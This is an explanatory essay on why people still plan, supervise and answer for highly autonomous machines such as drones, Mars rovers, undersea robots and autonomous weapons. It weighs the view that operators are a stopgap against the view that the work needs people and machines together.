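# Why human operators remain in highly autonomous systems

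## Who still works in systems called autonomous

In engineering, an autonomous system usually means a machine that does much of a task without a person steering it from moment to moment. Familiar examples are uncrewed vehicles such as military drones, planetary rovers, robot submarines, and the camera-carrying robots that rescue teams send into collapsed buildings.

People still work in systems called autonomous. Some are operators, who direct, supervise or intervene in the operation of a particular machine or group of machines while it is in use. Others plan, repair, analyse or command. The US Air Force is developing robot aircraft that largely fly themselves beside a crewed one, while a pilot in the formation oversees any use of force, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). In December 2025 an AI model chose the route for two drives by NASA's Mars rover Perseverance,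 and engineers checked the commands before sending them, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Under water, robots inspect seabed cables and pipelines by themselves for long stretches, but their designers usually leave people a way to step in. At a collapsed building, a rescuer steers a robot through gaps too dangerous for people to enter and searches its camera feed for survivors.

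Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues named the same four sectors in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), when they observed that virtually all of the most challenging deployments up to then had put experts in crucial roles. Why those experts are there is disputed, partly because of the word "autonomous".

### Two senses of "autonomous"

In everyday use, "autonomous" covers two properties. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can carry out a task without help. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. Self-directedness is how far people permit a machine to act without outside control, which is closer to the meaning in "autonomous region".

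Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can vary independently, as a robot vacuum cleaner shows. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) uses one as its example of self-sufficiency because it can clean a room without assistance. If its owner lets it run only in the living room, only at the press of a button, and only while someone is at home, it keeps that ability but has almost no freedom to use it. If the owner instead lets it roam at any hour through a workshop full of loose cables, it is high in self-directedness but low in self-sufficiency, because someone will eventually have to untangle it.

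NASA kept its early Mars rovers from using all their abilities because a mistake would have cost so much. Instead, a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error over-trust, in which people give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant.

The same machine can count as fully autonomous or not autonomous at all, depending on whether autonomy is judged by ability or by permission. Johnson and colleagues describe a computer that can find the options, select one and carry it out without help, but does so only at a person's request and with a person's approval. Other roboticists make a similar distinction. *Autonomy Reconsidered* describes a pattern of definitions that pair a robot's capability with its relationship to a human partner.

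Self-sufficiency also depends on the task. A household thermostat needs no help indoors, but it would if it were installed outdoors in Antarctica. Some of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, failed because they could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They could have been called fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation. A reader therefore learns very little from the label "autonomous" alone about who still works in a system.

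Official definitions tend to conflate the two senses or to use one without saying so. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This definition depends on whether anyone has to intervene, so a weapon could meet it and still choose its targets badly.

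### Supervisory control and the loop

Operators of autonomous systems often do no steering. They work under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes at intervals while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. The computer reads its sensors, compares the readings with what the person asked for, makes a correction and repeats, a cycle engineers call a control loop. They liken the person to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. A lift with an attendant is about the simplest case. The doors close by themselves, and the attendant presses a button to reopen them for a late passenger.

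Supervisory control suits machines that communicate with their operators over a long delay. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so the signal delay rules out steering a rover with a joystick. The rover makes urgent corrections itself, and the delay slows only the operators' commands and the rover's reports.

The usual terms for how much say a supervisor has over a given action also refer to a loop, but this one is a loop of decisions. A person is *in* the loop if the machine cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on* the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can veto. A person is *out* of the loop if nobody can affect the action in time. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons in the same way, by whether a human must command each use of force,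 can override it, or has no input.

A weapon with a human supervisor may still be classed as autonomous. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a person "on the loop" as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. An operator who has half a second to veto an attack, for example, is effectively out of the loop. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" is broader, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, and also includes weapons that a human supervises and has the power to stop.

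Another difficulty is that people draw the loop in different places. *Principles into Practice* uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance after launch.

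Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop terms like "in the loop". He argues that they suggest a continuous human watch over each weapon, which even conventional munitions do not have, and he prefers to speak of human judgment before the use of force. He wants the military to adopt more autonomy, and the change of wording would suit that aim, but his main example is a good one. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. Normally a person controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than a human could. The operator has then decided to let the gun fire at incoming threats, but does not decide on each shot. "In the loop" is still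 a meaningful term here if one specifies which of these actions it refers to.

### The jobs in a mission

In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did much to define the field, lists six things that a supervisor of automation does: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The supervisor plans and programs before a mission, monitors, diagnoses and intervenes during it, and does most of the learning afterwards. The list covers only the supervisor, but a mission also employs other people.

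Before the mission, someone has to set the goal. Scientists decide what a rover should examine, and a military commander decides whether to authorise force and for what purpose. Planners then turn the goal into instructions the machine can carry out. For 28 years, human "drivers" have studied images of the Martian surface and plotted each rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The AI model did this job in December 2025. Planners also decide in advance what the vehicle should do if the link fails or the weather worsens, and how much it may decide for itself.

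Human involvement can begin years before a machine is used, with the people who design and approve it. Some kinds of autonomous weapon must pass two extra reviews by senior US defence officials, one before formal development and one before use in the field. Holland Michel reports in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026) that some participants in diplomatic talks on these weapons say even an engineer who codes part of the targeting software exercises a degree of human control over the eventual strike.

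During the mission, the operator supervises the vehicle by monitoring its position, sensors, communications and health, diagnosing any problems, and taking over if necessary. In larger military operations, several people share this work. One handles the vehicle and its sensors, a team leader revises the plan and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander judges whether the plan still fits the situation. Analysts may also study the pictures during the mission, because troops in the field want them while they are still current.

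Jobs can also move between phases. The Perseverance rover now has software called the On Board Planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot, which wastes less time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The plan from Earth no longer has to fix in advance the decisions that the rover makes during the day.

After the mission, analysts interpret the recordings of targets such as a pipeline weld or a suspected missile site. Mechanics repair and refuel the vehicles that return. Planetary rovers don't return, so people on Earth diagnose their faults and send them new software. Planners and designers use what went wrong to improve the next mission. A commander is responsible in all three phases. The commander authorises the mission, can change or halt it while it runs if the link allows, and must answer for it afterwards.

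Few of the people who still work in systems called autonomous are operators in the strict sense. A machine can run for hours without an operator but still depend on all the others. American military programmes up to 2012 put most of their autonomy effort into the predictable middle of a mission, such as following a planned route. Automating that part changes little about the work at the start and end of the mission.

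### Three meanings of "needed"

One possible reason people are still needed is that machines cannot yet do the task. If so, as machines improve, each vehicle should need fewer people, operators should intervene less often, and eventually nobody should be needed for tasks that machines have mastered. Air & Space Forces Magazine expressed this expectation when it called the Predator and Reaper drones "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank recommended supervisory control for underwater robots in 1978 because nobody then knew how to build a machine that could manage alone. But they also wrote that as computers replaced some human functions, the demands on other human functions would grow.

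That remark points to another meaning, on which neither the person nor the machine does the task well alone. Sheridan holds that some combination of the two is better than either, and Bradshaw and colleagues argue that joint work with people was, or should have been, part of these missions from the start. A better machine changes the human job without abolishing it. Someone who used to steer now sets goals and checks progress. On this view, the number of staff could rise or fall, but people and machines together will keep outperforming the machine alone, even as the machine improves. If the machine alone came to do some task as well as the two together, and continued to do so, the view would be wrong about that task.

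People who say a human must remain may instead mean that a person ought to be responsible for what happens. Better machine performance cannot refute this, because the question of who should answer for the outcome would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. If they are right, a person will remain however capable the machine becomes, but that person's role could vary. Horowitz is content for the commander who authorised the mission to be responsible, so a single commander might answer for a whole fleet that has no operators. Holland Michel writes that others in the weapons talks want a person to control the trigger. Human Rights Watch doubted that the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer could fairly be blamed for a fully autonomous weapon's crimes, and wanted such weapons banned.

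The same worker can be there for all of these reasons at once. The engineers who checked Perseverance's AI-planned routes may have been catching errors the model could not catch itself. They may have been adding knowledge of the rover and the mission that made the joint plan better than one made by either the engineers or the AI alone. Or NASA may simply have wanted people to answer for the commands sent to a rover that nobody can retrieve. Counting the people involved in December 2025 cannot show which of these reasons apply, but observing what happens to their jobs when the machine improves can. For each job in a mission, the question is whether, if the machine did the task as well as the best person does, the job would disappear, turn into different work, or stay with a person because someone has to answer for the result.

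## The case that human operators are a stopgap

Some officers and engineers expect an operator's job to disappear once a machine does it as well as the best person. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, made a similar point about commercial firms in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It said they can automate the easy parts of a problem first and leave the hard parts to people where that costs less, or "until the required technology matures". The Board urged the US military to adopt autonomy faster.

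The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) set out a timetable for automating unmanned aircraft. They would first take off, land and cruise by themselves, and later taxi, refuel and load cargo while people only watched. Between 2025 and 2047 they would engage targets automatically, fly in swarms and receive routine maintenance from other machines. The Air Force called the end result "a revolution in the roles of humans in air warfare".

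### Four arguments

People who hold this view first point out that machines have taken over many tasks once thought to require humans. They argue that the remaining tasks are not different in kind, so machines will eventually take over those too. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed six things that people did better than machines. When Air & Space Forces Magazine revisited the list in 2014, it judged that machines had probably become better at two of them: storing data for long periods and detecting dim lights and faint sounds. It still judged people better at improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment. In December 2025, an AI model plotted a Mars rover's route, a task that takes some judgment about terrain.

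Critics reply that some of the remaining tasks are different, usually because they require human intuition. In *Meat Versus Machines* (2024), Gerras and Hill, two professors at the US Army War College, argue against this exception. They write that the mind is "made of meat", not magic, and they reject the belief that people have spiritual access to the truth, because no test could confirm or refute it. Gut feelings that evolved for survival are often useful, but they also suggest that the earth is flat. Expert intuition is a more serious candidate, as when an experienced firefighter matches a blaze to remembered ones and quickly sees what to do. Gerras and Hill accept that this works where the environment is regular, practice is plentiful and feedback is quick and clear, but war seldom meets those conditions.

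This is a good case against a permanent human monopoly, but it does not show when the monopoly will end. It also does not show that a machine will be good at war, because late or missing feedback hampers a machine's learning as well. Gerras and Hill answer that a machine can survive mistakes that would kill a soldier, so it gets more chances to learn. That is true, but more chances do not make the feedback any clearer.

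One argument is that an operator can control a machine only if messages get through and events are slow enough for a person to react. Autonomy matters most where a long signal delay, a jammed link or a very fast attack rules this out, so the machine has to act alone. The case looks strongest in cyber defence. Terry Halvorsen, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, wanted software that would detect an attack and quarantine part of a network by itself. "I can't have people in that loop," he said in 2016, according to the trade publication C4ISRNET.

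The argument rules out human involvement only while the machine is acting. People can still choose the mission and set its limits hours beforehand. C4ISRNET reported that David Scheidt of Johns Hopkins University, who also stressed decision speed, told a military conference that autonomy is less valuable when there is more time to decide. The argument therefore hardly applies to slow work such as planning.

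Operators also need pay, training and sleep, and they make mistakes. If a machine can do the same work more cheaply, without rest and with fewer errors, whoever runs the mission should use the machine. In 2009 the Air Force expected a set of changes, chiefly letting one crew control several aircraft, to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, forecasts AI staff officers who will "never sleep, never eat, never take a break", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). Gerras and Hill cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' clinical predictions with those of simple statistical methods and found that the statistical methods did as well or better. Other studies found that experts who saw the same data twice often reached different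 conclusions.

The evidence that replacing operators saves money is weaker than the evidence on error. The Air Force expected personnel costs to shift "from operations, maintenance, and training to design and development", so some of the savings on operators would pay for programmers. The Defense Science Board wrote only that uncrewed aircraft "are believed to" cut costs over time, and admitted that savings were harder to quantify for the military than for business.

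The last argument is that human review can itself lower a system's performance. A person who reviews a machine's decisions will overturn some of them, and each review takes time. Once the machine is better than the reviewer, the reviewer will overturn more good decisions than bad ones, so removing the review improves performance. Gerras and Hill think that having people in an AI-run kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, will "almost certainly" lower performance in this way.

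Whether it happens depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, *c* the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. If all errors cost the same and reviewing takes no time, the check helps only when

*c*(1 − *p*) > *f p*.

As machines improve, it gets much harder for a human reviewer to be useful. Suppose the reviewer catches half the machine's errors. If the machine is right 80% of the time, review reduces errors overall only if the reviewer spoils fewer than one in eight of the machine's correct decisions. If the machine is right 98% of the time, the limit is about one in a hundred.

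However, the argument's second premise does not always hold. A reviewer who is worse than the machine overall can still help if the two make different mistakes. Some errors may also do more harm than others. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless veto, the reviewer in the second example can veto about one good decision in ten before doing more harm than good. Preventing an error that kills friendly troops could justify many needless vetoes. The Defense Science Board's case for speed is weak here because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* pointed out, the Board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

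### Human-computer chess

Chess is the best-known case of people working with machines that later no longer needed their help. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov went on to develop "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any such team. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) reports that two amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their machines.

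Chess players called human-machine teams centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth, and the Pentagon took up the idea. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) reports that Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, told the story of Kasparov's defeat in a 2015 speech promoting such teams. *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) also uses chess to explain how people and machines could fight together.

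As chess programs improved, humans had less and less to add. In centaur games, where a human and a program play as a team, the human "does not add any value" at 30 to 60 seconds a move, according to the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*. That finding applies to fast play, and someone with hours to think has a better chance of catching the program's errors, although stronger programs make fewer mistakes.

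On the stopgap view, other work will go through the same stages, with people performing best at first, then human-machine teams, and finally machines alone. If so, a team's success today is no evidence that it will last, because the work may only have reached the middle stage. Later experiments on human-AI combinations offer evidence about how general this pattern is.

But chess differs from field work in ways that made it unusually easy to automate. Its rules are fixed, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but nobody can simulate a collapsed building that accurately. The goal in chess is always checkmate, whereas scientists have to decide whether a rock is worth a day of a rover's time, and a commander may change the objective halfway through a mission. Chess players also see the whole board, while a drone's operator sees only what the sensors pick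 up, and an enemy may be trying to fool those sensors. Similarly, the Defense Science Board noted that a firm can often arrange the environment to suit its machines, but troops in war have to work in whatever environment they find.

Defenders of the stopgap view can reply that people also struggle with uncertainty. Gerras and Hill conclude from Meehl's work that statistical models have the advantage in complex, noisy settings, where people are supposed to excel. Such conditions therefore do not by themselves favour the human, though they do make a machine harder to train and test. A statistical model also relies on past patterns continuing, and an enemy who learns which patterns the model uses has a strong reason to change them. Chess is good evidence that the human contribution can fade, but it is a poor guide to how soon that will happen in other fields.

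### Fewer people, or none

Few of these writers want to remove everyone. Thomas Adams came close in a US Army War College journal in 2001, suggesting that future generations might see tactical warfare "as properly the business of machines". Petraeus expects command systems to gather data from autonomous sensors and direct weapons with little or no human involvement, and thinks the first could appear by 2030. Gerras and Hill want the United States to develop AI that makes lethal decisions itself, but they ask researchers only to start from the assumption that human intuition has no inherent advantage, and then test it. In the third essay of their series, published in War Room in 2024, they acknowledge that advanced systems may hit limits and that people may "remain the center of military decision-making".

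Others want fewer operators, each in charge of more machines. In the Air Force's plan, one pilot directs a whole swarm, and commanders decide how much autonomy to grant for each type of mission. The Air Force promises that people will be able to override the system "instantaneously", but it also expects machines to observe, decide and act in microseconds or less. Nobody can override a decision that is made and carried out in a microsecond, so the person could at most stop the decisions that follow.

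The Defense Science Board expected the division of work between humans and machines to vary by mission and change over time, but it reserved changes to the mission's parameters and rules of engagement for humans. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, goes further and says humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". That promise does not depend on what machines can do, so Cooper is not treating the person who decides to fire as a stopgap.

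A more immediate worry is that operators cannot keep up. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said in December 2026 that the mental load was "literally overwhelming" them. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are robot aircraft meant to fly beside crewed ones. Cropsey wants software to make the pilot's choices as simple as using a phone, with a person still responsible for lethal decisions. Supporters of the stopgap view could take the overload as a reason to automate the pilot's job too, but it also suggests that adding autonomous aircraft can make more work for the people who remain.

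Sparrow and Henschke expect teams of humans to work under the command of an AI, and they call these teams minotaurs. According to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, they expect this because AI is better at the thinking that war requires than robots are at replacing the human body. If they are right, the supervisor could be replaced before the infantry soldier or the mechanic, and the stopgap view would be right about operators but not, at least for a long time, about people who work with their hands.

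### When the gap would close

The view is of little practical use without a date, because a military should stop training operators if it expects to need none in three years, but should still be building their careers if it expects to need them for another 20. Past predictions of the date have been unreliable. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that drones might no longer need squadrons of pilots and sensor operators in "five or 10 years". In October 2026 Petraeus still described a reduced need for drone pilots as a future development. The Air Force replaced its 38-year flight plan with *RPA Vector* (2014) after only five years.

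Forecasts for AI in general also differ. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026).

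Both could be right, because a machine might match an ordinary person's thinking years before machines can do all human work. Operators could be needed throughout those years, since they are trained specialists and a machine that only matches a typical person may not be able to replace them. A vehicle that loses its link also has to run its AI on board, with whatever computing power and electricity it can carry.

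The stopgap view is hard to refute unless it includes a date or a standard of performance, because its holders can always say that the technology is not yet mature. Gerras and Hill reject the belief that humans have special access to truth because no test could count against it, and their own side's claims should be testable too. On the stopgap view, operators remain until machines are good enough, so their presence in 2026 does not refute it. A law requiring an operator would not refute it either, since legislators may have reasons other than performance.

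Stronger evidence against the stopgap view would come from tasks that a machine already does better than the best person. If teams of people and machines kept beating the machine alone at such a task through several generations of better machines, with no more time or information than the machine had, the person would be more than a stopgap there. Evidence that a mature system did worse after its operators left, because of faults they used to catch, would also count against the view. Staffing figures could count against the hope of needing fewer people, if they included planners, mechanics and programmers as well as operators. If the total staff for each mission stayed level while machines took over more of the flying, automation would have moved the work to other people.

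## The case that the work itself needs people and machines together

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automation usually moves work to other people and creates new work. Their 2013 article is a short polemic against seven beliefs about autonomous systems, including the belief that a fully autonomous machine would no longer need to work with people. The authors deny that experts held crucial roles with drones, rovers and other machines "merely to make up for the current limitations on machine capabilities". They argue that joint work with people was, or should have been, part of the mission.

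The experts' presence cannot show which view is right, because the stopgap view predicts it too. The words "should have been" also turn an observation about past missions into advice on how to run them. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some jobs, such as some in industrial manufacturing, so they need reasons to think that more demanding work is different.

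### Competence depends on the situation

A machine may perform well in the conditions its designers planned for and fail abruptly outside them, a tendency called brittleness. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who co-wrote the 2013 article, describes one cause in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015). A machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Suppose a drone is set to follow a truck because of the man driving it. If the man gets out and walks away, the drone may keep following the truck perfectly, while an analyst who knows why the truck mattered will follow the man.

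People have limits too, even those most people would call highly autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a US Navy SEAL, a special-operations sailor, relies on teammates for work that no individual can do, and on the rest of the Navy for the mission.

The Defense Science Board made the same comparison in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), writing that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It told commanders that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree", which the 2013 article misquotes as "all machines". The claim is weaker than it sounds, because "to some degree" could mean working a drone's camera all day or reading a status report once a week.

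Bradshaw and colleagues cite the Defense Science Board's report in support, but the two sources are not independent, because the Board listed Woods, one of those colleagues, as a member of the panel that wrote the report. The panel also expected good design to let vehicles operate "with less manpower", so it did not think that people and machines working together always requires the same number of people.

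### Why automating part of a job changes the rest

Woods uses the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. For example, a pilot who flies an aircraft while searching the ground with a camera always knows when the aircraft is about to turn, and so where the camera will point next. If an autopilot takes over the flying, the person searching has to coordinate with it, learning about turns from a display and telling it when something on the ground deserves a second pass.

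The new work is harder if the machine communicates badly. Woods calls capable machines that do not show people what they are doing "strong silent automation". Their operators keep asking what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Bradshaw and colleagues compare such a machine to a coworker who does every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone else. In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) argued that developers underestimate how much coordination their machines will need in complex operations. They also argued that machines are worse at coordinating than people, which leaves people to do most of it.

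A related mistake is to assume that a machine simply multiplies a worker's output. If a worker can inspect 10 kilometres of pipeline a day and a robot can cover ten times that, a manager might expect the pair to inspect 100. But someone still has to plan the robot's dives, notice when it has drifted off course and interpret ten times as many pictures. Bradshaw and colleagues give the everyday example of writing an essay on a computer, which is faster than using a pencil in some ways and slower in others, such as during a power cut, and takes different skills.

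These examples show that a manager cannot work out the benefit of a machine from its speed alone, though the benefit may still be large. The pipeline team might inspect 60 kilometres a day, which would be an excellent result for one worker.

### What happens to the time saved

Even when a machine saves effort, its users may take advantage of that to work faster or take on more. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the law of stretched systems: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". If an autopilot cuts the work of watching a road from six hours to one, a commander could let the operator rest for five hours, but the law predicts that the commander will ask the operator to watch six roads instead.

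Woods's main evidence comes from a 1996 history of the Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks. The historians found that almost none of it reduced their workload, because leaders used each advance to demand more. Woods thinks the same passage could have come from studies of hospitals or air traffic control.

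The law is plausible where people always want more, as commanders do with surveillance, but less so where demand is limited. Building owners did not give lift attendants more ambitious work once passengers could press the buttons themselves. The law also concerns only the amount of work, not who does it. If a machine could watch the other five roads as well, the commander's wish for more surveillance would not create a job for a person.

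The roboticist Robin Murphy, who co-chaired the 2012 Defense Science Board panel, drew another law from studies of search-and-rescue operations. As *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) states it, any deployed robot will fall short of its intended level of autonomy, and this will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people involved. Developers who expect a robot to work alone have little reason to build good displays and controls for a helper, so whoever has to help the robot when it gets stuck must do so without them.

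The Board found a similar pattern in American uncrewed systems used in war. Troops used many of them in ways the developers had not foreseen, and units needed extra staff to work around the machines' limitations. But the Board attributed much of the trouble to the Pentagon rushing the systems into combat without enough testing, training or support. The systems might have needed less help if the Pentagon had taken more time to prepare them.

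Murphy's law is more useful as a warning to planners than as a literal claim. The warning is that a robot will probably need more help than its specification suggests. It cannot be literally true that "any" deployment will fall short, because a designer could meet a target by setting it low enough. The warning would stay useful as long as developers overestimated their machines, however good the machines became.

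### Mindell's forty years of examples

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a qualified pilot, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he rejects three "myths": that vehicles naturally progress from human control to remote control to full autonomy, that machines replace human jobs one for one, and that robots can operate entirely on their own. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he said he was arguing from "40 years' worth of examples" rather than from first principles.

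Undersea exploration is perhaps his best example. For decades engineers expected fully automated submersibles to be the next step, but these became less useful as communications improved, because a submersible does better with even a little contact with people. This is a good reply to the argument that machines must act alone because messages cannot get through, since engineers can remove that obstacle where a better link is possible.

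Early planners of the Apollo programme expected the spacecraft to fly itself to the Moon with the astronauts as passengers. Partly because the astronauts objected, engineers instead used the computer to give them control over the landing. Much of an airliner's flying is now automated, but Mindell says pilots still catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

Mindell also draws on his own work with Jason, an undersea robot connected to a ship by a cable. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from his book, describes Jason's control room on the ship, where a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a data logger ran the dive and a chief scientist directed it from behind the pilot. Up to 20 others might crowd in. Their constant talk about what they were seeing helped give them a sense of being on the seafloor. But Jason had almost no autonomy. Even when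 it held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship was controlling it. Jason is therefore a good example of what people gain from a remote-controlled robot, but it provides little evidence about whether a highly autonomous robot would need people.

More generally, the 40 years of examples also fit the stopgap view, which predicts that people would have stayed because machines were much less capable then. The undersea and Apollo cases are stronger evidence than the rest because engineers moved towards human involvement as the technology improved. But they improved the communications and controls as well as the machine's ability to act alone, and neither case shows what people would do once a machine could handle the whole mission better than they could.

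### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* offers a theory of why people remain in these systems. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is "bounded" because people cannot work out the best choice in a complicated world. Instead, they build a simplified model of the world and choose sensibly within it. Schraagen argues that machines are autonomous in the same limited way. A machine can act by itself in the simplified world its designers prepared it for, but the real world is far more varied.

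Schraagen starts from a definition of full autonomy in which the machine must keep functioning in its environment, work without help, and set its own goals and strategy. Bounded autonomy relaxes these requirements, so a machine might function for a limited time, depend on settings that people chose earlier, and pursue goals that people gave it.

Schraagen then separates platform autonomy, which is what a weapon does by itself after someone activates it, from mission autonomy, which covers what it should do and within what limits. A loitering munition, for example, circles over an area until it finds something that matches a target profile, such as an enemy radar, and then flies into it. People write the profile and choose the area, although nobody picks the particular radar. Hundreds of people can spend months choosing targets for a military campaign, and someone who looks only at the munition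 in flight will miss nearly all of them.

This usefully corrects the idea that no human is involved when a machine attacks by itself. But people who do all their work before launch are planners and commanders, so the point gives no reason to keep an operator during the flight. Simon's argument also began with people. If people and machines both have limits, having limits cannot explain why people should set the bounds for machines.

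Schraagen answers that a weapon able to rewrite its own rules would be too unpredictable for a responsible commander to accept. That could remain true of a very capable machine, but it would then be a reason to withhold permission and no longer a claim that the machine lacked ability.

### Driverless cars as a test

Mindell and Schraagen both use driverless cars to support their case. Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, for technical and social reasons. Schraagen recalls that Elon Musk promised "complete autonomy" by 2017, and that Uber, Lyft, Volkswagen and Ford had all given up their self-driving efforts by the end of 2022. Schraagen expects AI-controlled weapons to disappoint similarly and argues that the technology "may never materialize". Yet in the same chapter, Schraagen cites a *New Scientist* report that Ukraine was already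 using drones that found and attacked military targets by themselves.

The cars have also done better than these predictions suggest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has carried paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Mindell's broader claim, that the most advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot somewhere in the network, holds up better because a Waymo car can request advice from remote staff. But that claim is much easier to satisfy, since an adviser who helps when a car gets stuck does far less than a driver. If any human contact counts as proof that the work needs people, the claim will hold under almost any amount of automation.

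Schraagen's better argument is that driving involves other people. A driver with the right of way may still wait for a cyclist who is approaching fast and avoiding eye contact. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go first when the light turns green, if the oncoming driver lets them. A self-driving car has to tell such customs apart from bad driving, and it has to coordinate with people on the road whether or not anyone supervises it.

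### If machines became as adaptable as people

Bradshaw and colleagues base their case in part on a difference in ability. They wrote that even the brightest machines would be limited in how generally they could reason, adapt, deal with others and sense the world, whereas people, though fallible, can reason in many ways and are sensitive to context. They expected this difference to last "for the foreseeable future". The US Air Force similarly judged it unlikely that autonomy would work perfectly for every function in the foreseeable future.

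These are forecasts about capability, so this part of the case is the stopgap view with a distant date for replacing people. *The autonomy paradox* forecast more precisely that engineers could solve the main problems of self-sufficiency and self-directedness within a decade, but might not be able to build machines that understand context and intent. It described an imagined team in which software searched the data while a person noticed that trucks carrying mattresses led to bomb-making sites.

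The forecast about generality is already out of date, since a single AI model can now write software, describe a photograph and hold a conversation. Skill with words and pictures does not make a machine reliable in a collapsed building, so people may keep an advantage there for some time. This leaves open how much of the argument would still hold if they lost that advantage.

Competence would still depend on the situation, but this would not show that a machine needs a human partner. A SEAL's partners are mostly other SEALs, and a robot's partners could likewise be other robots. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves write that machines depend on "humans (and other agents)".

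Dividing a job would still create coordination work, as it does in all-human teams, but a machine that could do the whole job would not have to divide it. In the earlier example, the pilot who both flew and searched did not have to tell anyone about the next turn, and a machine that did both would not have to either. The need to coordinate with a person is therefore greatest when automation is partial, and could shrink as it becomes complete.

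If one AI needs supervision, a second could set its goals, watch for mismatches between its model and the world, and step in. But two AIs trained in similar ways may have the same blind spots, while a person is more likely to make different mistakes. That is a good reason to keep a human check for now. It will remain a good reason only if the person catches enough errors that the machines miss, and a more varied set of machines might catch those too.

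### Recent replies

Researchers in human-machine teaming, the study of how people and machines work together, have continued to develop the argument. IJtsma and Hargis write in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* that robots need more skill at cooperating with people as they become more advanced. They treat coordination as a task that designers should plan for like any other.

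Their method represents a mission as a graph, with arrows connecting each function, such as mapping a building, to the resources it uses or produces, such as the finished map. The designer assigns the functions to people and robots. If a robot makes the map and a rescuer uses it to plan a search, the rescuer depends on the robot. The designer then adds the work of coordinating, including what each party must know about the other. For example, the operator must know the robot's battery level. A simulation shows how these demands rise and fall during the mission.

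IJtsma and Hargis offer this as a way to explore designs before anyone builds a robot, and do not claim that it predicts how a real team will perform. It reveals hidden work but does not show that people must do that work, since a designer could assign every function to robots.

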